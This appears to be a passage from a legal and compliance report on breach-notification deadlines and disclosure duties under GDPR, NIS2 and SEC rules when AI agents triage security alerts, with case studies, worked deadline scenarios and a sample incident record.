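Under NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act, notifying doesn't in itself increase an organisation's liability, but this protection doesn't cover what the notice says. The GDPR allows fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the duties in Articles 33 and 34. An honest early estimate that later changes is unlikely to count as a violation, because the GDPR provides for approximate figures and later additions. Concealing known facts in a notice violates the duty to describe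 the breach.

In the United States, it is a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to a federal agency, and CISA's proposed rule would expressly apply that law to CIRCIA reports. Statements to investors carry more risk because some of the securities laws the SEC enforces require only negligence, so a company can break them by publishing a misleading statement that it believed but should have checked.

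The best-known cases are from October 2024, when four companies settled with the SEC over what they had told investors about intrusions linked to SolarWinds. Attackers had hidden a backdoor in an update to SolarWinds' Orion software, and thousands of organisations installed the update in 2020. The four companies' filings predate Item 1.05, so the cases concern misleading statements rather than missed deadlines.

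| Company | Penalty | What it told investors | What it left out, according to the SEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | $4 million | Cyberattacks were a hypothetical risk | It knew of two intrusions, in which attackers had taken gigabytes of data |
| Avaya | $1 million | The intruder had accessed a limited number of emails | The intruder had also accessed at least 145 files in its cloud storage |
| Check Point | $995,000 | Intrusions were a risk, in generic terms | It knew that it had been affected itself |
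| Mimecast | $990,000 | A partial account of the attack | The nature of the stolen code and the number of encrypted credentials accessed |

The companies neither admitted nor denied the findings. Avaya's case is the most useful for people who write incident summaries, because its statement about emails was true but misleading because of what it left out. The SEC also penalised Unisys for poor disclosure controls, the procedures that should get information from the security team to the people who write the filings.

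Two of the five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented. They accused the SEC of judging the companies with hindsight and doubted that investors would have cared about some of the missing details. The objection is reasonable for Mimecast, because the company had already disclosed the attack and the order concerned technical facts in its account. It is much weaker for Unisys, which described a risk as hypothetical when it had already happened twice.

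A federal court had taken a similar view of early disclosures in July 2024, in the SEC's case against SolarWinds itself. SolarWinds had announced the attack two days after learning of it. The judge dismissed the claims about that announcement, noting that the company was early in its investigation and its understanding was still changing. The judge let the SEC proceed only with claims about a description of security practices that the company had published on its website years earlier.

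In December 2024 the SEC fined Flagstar, an American bank, $3.55 million for misleading investors about a 2021 breach that affected about 1.5 million people. It has since retreated in part. In February 2025, under new leadership, it set up a cyber unit whose priorities include fraudulent disclosure by public companies about cybersecurity. That November it dropped what remained of the SolarWinds case, but said the decision didn't necessarily reflect its position on any other case. The emphasis on fraud suggests that the SEC is now less likely to pursue a careless omission like Avaya's. But the laws behind the 2024 orders didn't change, and shareholders can sue over statements they consider fraudulent.

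## What should be done with an unverified AI finding when a deadline is running?

A person should check the finding within hours. If the team can't finish checking before the earliest plausible deadline, it should send the regulator a first notice stating what is still uncertain. Letters to affected people and statements to investors can usually wait for confirmation. No regulator or court seems to have decided whether an AI agent's finding makes a company aware of a breach, so the company has to work out the earliest deadline itself.

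### One weekend, four possible deadlines

Suppose an agent reports at 02:00 on a Saturday that a warehouse manager's account has copied files from a customer server to an outside address, and flags this as a theft of customer data. Nobody works in the SOC at weekends, so an analyst first opens the alert at 09:00 on Monday. The analyst speaks to the manager, reads the server's logs and confirms at 15:00 that an intruder took the files. The GDPR's 72-hour notification period could start at any of four times.

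| Awareness begins when | Time | Notice due | Time left after confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent flags the theft | Saturday 02:00 | Tuesday 02:00 | 11 hours |
| An analyst on weekend duty would have confirmed it | Saturday 09:00 | Tuesday 09:00 | 18 hours |
| The analyst reads the alert | Monday 09:00 | Thursday 09:00 | 66 hours |
| The analyst confirms the theft | Monday 15:00 | Thursday 15:00 | 72 hours |

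The second row assumes that somebody opens the alert within an hour and then needs the same six hours to check it.

The argument for the first row is that an agent may have already run the searches an analyst would run, whereas a detection rule only reports a match. If so, the short investigation that the EDPB allows before a company counts as aware is arguably over when the agent reports. A company that lets its agent close alerts without review also has a weak case for disregarding the agent's verdict when it escalates one.

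The argument for the last row relies on the EDPB's example of a possible intrusion, in which the company becomes aware once it has checked its systems and confirmed that the intruder reached personal data. Until then, it has only a suspicion. The strength of that suspicion depends on the agent's record. If the agent had 16% precision, like the triage agent in this report's first worked example, about five in six of its flags would be wrong, which is far from reasonable certainty. If 95% of an agent's flags for data theft have proved correct, the company will find it much harder to argue that it needed a person to check before it could be sure.

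Counting the deadline from the flag would also have an odd result under NIS2, because the 24-hour early warning would be due at 02:00 on Sunday, 31 hours before anyone had read the alert. A regulator might answer that an essential service should have somebody on duty.

The British test may be easier to meet. In 2020, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) rejected Marriott's argument that it had to be reasonably certain of a breach before notifying. According to Clifford Chance's *UK Information Commissioner Imposes Second Significantly Reduced GDPR Penalty* (2020), it is enough that a company can reasonably conclude that a breach is likely. If the agent's flags are usually right, an analyst could reach that conclusion after reading one, which points to the third row.

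The EDPB's guidelines are probably best read as making a company "aware" when it confirms the finding, but this company shouldn't rely on that reading. Of the 61 hours between the flag and the confirmation, 55 passed before anyone looked. A regulator could well say that the company ought to have known by Saturday morning.

### How regulators have treated earlier alerts

Three decisions involve warnings that came well before the notice. None of the warnings came from a language model.

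The Marriott case is the most helpful to a company that waits. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Marriott penalty notice*, the attacker set off an automatic alert on database tables that included card details on 7 September 2018, and the contractor running the database told Marriott the next day. Marriott started an investigation, and on 19 November it decrypted two files that the attacker had deleted and found personal data in them. It notified the ICO three days later. The ICO first proposed to find that Marriott had broken the 72-hour rule, but it dropped the point and dated Marriott's awareness to 19 November, 73 days after the alert. It still fined Marriott £18.4 million for poor security.

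Marriott was investigating during those 73 days, whereas Capita, a British outsourcing company, did not act promptly on an alert. According to the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025), security software raised a high-severity alert at 08:00 on 22 March 2023, minutes after an employee's machine downloaded a malicious file. Capita aimed to respond to such alerts within an hour but took 58 hours to isolate the machine. The attacker took over an administrator's account in little more than four hours, later stole data on about 6.7 million people, and released ransomware on 31 March. Capita notified the ICO that evening.

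The ICO counted the 72 hours from when Capita discovered the attack and found the notice on time. This is weak evidence that an unread alert can't start the time limit, because the first stolen data left Capita's network only 49 hours before the notice. But the ICO treated the slow response itself as a security failure, one of two that led to fines totalling £14 million. Capita objected that the one-hour target was internal and not required by law. The ICO replied that it could consider such targets when judging whether security was adequate, and found that 16 comparable services aimed for about the same time.

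When the Irish regulator investigated Twitter, the company blamed its delay on the holidays, which is the excuse that matters most for the weekend example. An outside contractor had told Twitter's American parent company about the software fault on 29 December 2018, but staff didn't start reviewing it until 2 January. Three of those four days were a weekend and New Year's Day. The Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry Concerning Twitter International Company (‘TIC’)* (2020) rejected the excuse, partly because Twitter's service keeps running on holidays. Even so, the regulator set the latest date for awareness at 3 January, when staff first assessed the fault as a potential breach, rather than at 29 December.

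So regulators have treated an organization as aware from the time people reached a conclusion about the incident, or should have reached one. They have punished slow handling of alerts separately. An agent's written verdict is closer to a conclusion than any of these warnings was, so a regulator could treat it differently.

### When the agent dismisses the alert

Now suppose the agent decides the copying was a routine backup and closes the alert. Three weeks later, a customer finds the stolen records for sale, and the company confirms the theft at 11:00 on a Monday. The 72 hours most naturally start then, so the notice would be due at 11:00 on Thursday.

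A regulator could object that the company was warned three weeks earlier, and treat the delay as a failure to notify. The company would answer that it acted on the warning, because its agent investigated and found nothing wrong. This answer is much stronger if the company can produce the agent's searches, a tested miss rate for this kind of alert and the results of checking a sample of closed alerts. If its only record is the word "benign", it will struggle to show that an investigation took place.

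A company is unlikely to avoid responsibility by blaming its software. Capita's security tool had graded its alert as high rather than critical, which the ICO considered too low for malware that often precedes ransomware. The ICO treated the grading as a sign that Capita didn't assess threats effectively. Marriott likewise remained responsible although it had hired a contractor to manage the network, so a company that buys its agent from a vendor should expect the same treatment.

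The notice should mention the original alert and the dismissal. If the notice said only "We discovered the theft on Monday", it would be true, but the regulator would not learn that the company had a warning three weeks earlier. The Irish regulator faulted Twitter for this kind of gap in its records, which didn't explain why the news had taken so long to reach the responsible company.

### "No evidence of data theft"

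In the other variation, the analyst confirms on Monday that an intruder used the manager's account and asks the agent whether any data left the company. The agent searches the server's logs for large transfers, finds none and writes "no evidence of data theft". But the server had stopped sending logs on Friday evening, so the search could not have found any transfers after that. This is the same empty-search error as in the triage tests, but here the company may include it in a report to a regulator.

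The sentence could stop the company from notifying at all. If the company does notify, it may tell customers that they needn't do anything. An accurate version would be: "The server's logs stop at 18:00 on Friday, so we can't yet tell whether the intruder copied customer files on Saturday."

The missing logs don't settle the legal question. In an EDPB example, a company that loses a USB key holding unencrypted personal data must notify even though it may never learn whether anyone read the data, because it has certainly lost the key. When logs are missing, the customer files are still on the server, so the team has to look for other evidence of theft, such as the volume of traffic at the company's internet connection or when somebody last opened the files. If the intruder deleted the logs, theft is more likely.

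Ordinary software can prevent most errors of this kind. Before the agent can report that it found nothing, a program checks whether the log contains records for the relevant machine and hours. If there are none, the program returns "no data for this period" instead of an empty list. A model could still misread that message, but the person checking the draft would see the message next to the claim.

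Twitter's notice handled a similar gap well. It reported 88,726 affected users in Europe and added that this count was probably too low because the company no longer had all the logs.

### How a wrong finding changes the notice

Counts of affected people go wrong even when specialists have months to make them. In January 2024, nine months after the attack, Capita told the ICO that about 1.1 million people were affected in cases where it controlled the data and 2.9 million where it handled data for clients. In September, it changed the figures to about 630,000 and 6.0 million. Capita had counted some people more than once in the 1.1 million and had left the pension services it managed out of the 2.9 million. An agent could easily make either mistake, by counting rows instead of people or by missing a system it had no permission to search.

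| Error in the agent's finding | Effect on the notice | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Count too low | Some people get no letter, and the company may wrongly think it is below a legal threshold | A further notice and more letters |
| Count too high | People who lost nothing change passwords or close accounts | A further notice and an apology |
| False reassurance | The company sends no notice, or customers take no precautions | A late notice that explains the delay |
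| False alarm | The company reports a breach that never happened | A message to the regulator, which records that there was no breach |

An undercount can matter a great deal near a reporting threshold. If the agent finds 480 affected Californians and the true number is 620, the company won't send the state's attorney general the required sample of its notice. False reassurance is usually the most harmful error, because it leaves people exposed and nobody has a reason to look again.

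### Notify early or wait?

The main argument for notifying early is that a notice is easy to correct. A first GDPR notice may be incomplete, and under EDPB guidance there is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach. The regulator can also advise on whether to warn the people affected, and this advice is most useful while they can still protect themselves.

One reason to wait is that an unchecked flag may be wrong. With precision of 16%, a company that notified after every flag would send about five false notices for each true one, and a regulator would soon stop reading them carefully. Drafting a notice also takes time from the people who should be stopping the attack. Sending one may oblige the company to inform its insurer or clients, and a hasty description can be hard to retract once opposing lawyers have a copy.

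Capita also asked the ICO for credit because it had reported within about 14 hours of the ransomware, and argued that refusing would encourage companies to wait until the last moment. The ICO refused because the law already requires notice without undue delay. Reporting early therefore does little to reduce a fine. But the same reasoning makes 72 hours an outer limit, so a company that knows enough on Monday can't safely wait until Thursday to give notice.

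In the weekend example, the two cases hardly conflict. The check took six hours, so waiting for it would have caused little delay if somebody had started on Saturday. Paging a person whenever the agent flags a possible data theft would help the company more than any choice about when to notify. Even with the weekend lost, the company has 11 hours between confirmation and the earliest deadline, so a short notice on Monday evening would be on time under all four readings.

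If the analyst still hasn't confirmed the theft by Monday evening, the company should probably send a notice that describes it as suspected, provided the agent's evidence is specific, such as a log entry recording the transfer. If the company has only an unexplained verdict from an agent that is usually wrong, it should keep checking and record why it waited. It shouldn't present an unverified finding as fact in a letter to the public or a filing for investors, because readers may act on it before a correction arrives. If people face immediate harm, the company can tell them what it suspects and what they can do.

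### Can a language model draft the notice?

A model can probably produce a readable draft from a good record, but the few public tests provide little evidence about accuracy. RadarFirst's *Why Generic LLMs Fall Short in Breach Notification Compliance* describes a trial of one leading model on American federal and state law and on foreign rules. The model generally identified the right laws and the basic contents of a notice. It did worst on deadlines, where it started the time limit from the wrong event, overlooked thresholds and gave deadlines that don't exist in the law. RadarFirst sells a competing product and doesn't name the model or give an error rate, so the results are useful as a list of what to check but don't show how often a model makes these mistakes.

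Some of the errors may come from the way people write about the law. Freshfields' *Innovating to reduce cyber risk*, which introduces the law firm's breach notification platform, gives the deadline for European filings as within 72 hours of "discovering the loss". That shorthand is reasonable in an advertisement, but the dispute in the weekend example is entirely about the difference between discovery and awareness. A model trained on many such summaries could easily give one deadline confidently and not mention the others.

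Regulators don't seem to have issued rules specifically for AI-drafted breach notices, so the ordinary duties apply and the company is responsible for every sentence. A sensible arrangement is for ordinary code to calculate the deadlines from a table that a lawyer maintains, and for the model to write only the description, using entries that people have checked. A team can test any drafting tool by giving it the weekend timeline. A good tool would prompt the team for who read the alert and when, or would give the earliest deadline with the reason it is uncertain.

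### Are prompts and drafts protected from disclosure?

In the United States, a company that is later sued may have to hand over what its staff typed into an AI system and the system's output. Two protections could cover these records. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The work product doctrine covers material prepared for litigation, usually by a lawyer or at a lawyer's request.

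Rakoff (2026), a federal judge in New York, refused both attorney-client privilege and work-product protection in *United States v. Heppner*. Bradley Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges, had used Anthropic's Claude on his own initiative to prepare about 31 documents on his defence, and later gave them to his lawyers. Rakoff found that the documents weren't privileged because Claude is not a lawyer, the provider's privacy policy allowed it to disclose users' data, and Heppner had not been seeking legal advice from Claude, which disclaims giving any. They weren't work product because no lawyer had asked for them. Rakoff wrote that if a lawyer had, Claude might "arguably" have acted like a professional assisting the lawyer, but he left that question open.

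A federal court in Michigan ruled differently that same month in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. Security Boulevard's *Perry Machine and the Case of the Privileged Prompt* (2026) explains that the court treated a person's AI-assisted preparation for a lawsuit as protected work product, even though that person had no lawyer. The two cases are partly compatible, since a person without a lawyer has to do a lawyer's work. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) warns against reading the New York decision as a rule that using AI always forfeits protection, because the judge applied long-standing principles.

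When an agent triages alerts as routine business, its log is probably unprotected under either decision, because no lawyer asked for the work and nobody expects a lawsuit yet. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Protecting Privilege and Confidentiality When Using AI Tools* (2026) says that material employees produce with AI in internal investigations may also have no protection if no lawyer directed the work. Wugmeister, Lawrence and Rodriguez, in *Privilege in the Age of AI*, advise companies to have a lawyer start and document any AI work meant for litigation. Even on business subscriptions, prompts and answers may be open to disclosure, according to JD Supra's *After Heppner*.

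The company could therefore keep two sets of documents. The SOC's record contains the facts, and the company should assume that regulators and opponents will read it. A lawyer can commission a separate analysis of the company's legal position. Moving everything into the lawyer's set would not help, because privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts and the GDPR requires a record from which the regulator can verify compliance. The Irish regulator found that Twitter's general incident reports and internal messages didn't amount to such a record.

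If the agent describes the theft as "confirmed" in its Saturday report, an opponent in court could quote the report as proof that the company knew on Saturday. The team should instruct the agent to describe the evidence and let only people call a finding "confirmed".

### What to keep, and who may see it

Courts are also beginning to ask for the prompts behind an expert's work. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon*, a case about a Connecticut fuel terminal, an expert's team used GPT-4o to select which documents the expert would read. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that a judge ruled in November that those prompts were part of the basis for the expert's opinion. The environmental group that hired the expert has until 18 December to hand them over, but nobody kept a complete set. A forensic expert who uses an agent to pick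 out relevant logs after a breach could also be ordered to hand over the prompts.

For each finding, the team should save the model's name and version, its instructions, every search with its result, and the verdict. It should also record when the agent raised the alert, when a person opened it and when they confirmed it, since the deadline depends on those times. The team should record automatic actions too. Capita told the ICO in 2025 that its software had stopped the malicious process at once, but its earlier answers hadn't mentioned this and the incident log didn't make it clear.

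The evidence may also be subject to confidentiality orders. Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, describes a ruling of 2 December in a trademark case between Airbnb and Alan Tillman. Tillman had given OpenAI's Codex access to a folder of Airbnb's confidential files and argued that he had never uploaded them. The judge held that giving access was enough to break the court's order, because Tillman hadn't first certified the required safeguards. Smith (2026), in *Morgan v. V2X Decision Marks Signals a Turning Point*, reports that another court allowed confidential material into an AI tool only if the provider's contract forbids training on it. Both rulings concern documents exchanged in lawsuits, but similar terms may apply to a company's investigation agent if its breach leads to a lawsuit.

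### A model entry

The entry below is for the original weekend example, as it might stand at 18:00 on Monday, with invented names and figures. The agent flagged the theft at 02:00 on Saturday. A. Novak opened the alert at 09:00 on Monday, because the SOC had no weekend cover, and confirmed it at 15:00.

| Statement | Status | Source | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody other than the manager used the manager's account to copy customer files early on Saturday | Confirmed fact | Server log; call with the manager | A. Novak, Monday 15:00 |
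| The files contain names, addresses and orders | Confirmed fact | Backup copies of the files | L. Ortiz, Monday 16:30 |
| About 12,000 people are affected | Machine inference | Agent's count of rows, which may include duplicates | Nobody yet |
| The intruder got the password from a phishing email | Machine inference | One suspicious email from Thursday | Nobody yet |
| Whether the intruder copied files before Friday | Unknown | No server logs before Friday 00:00 | A. Novak checked that the logs are missing |
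| Whether the intruder reached card details | Unknown | Nobody has searched the payment system | L. Ortiz to report by Tuesday 12:00 |

A statement becomes a confirmed fact only when a named person has opened the source. Reading the agent's summary doesn't count, because people who see a machine's verdict tend to accept it.

The first notice could then read: "An intruder copied customer files early on Saturday. The files contain names, addresses and orders. A preliminary automated count suggests that about 12,000 people are affected, but it may include duplicates. We have no server logs from before Friday, so we can't yet say whether the intruder copied anything earlier. We are still checking whether card details were involved." The notice omits the phishing theory because it rests on a single email and the regulator doesn't need it yet.

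On Tuesday, L. Ortiz removes the duplicates and counts 9,400 people. The team adds this count as a new row with its own time and source and leaves the old row in place, so the regulator can see why the second notice gives a different number.
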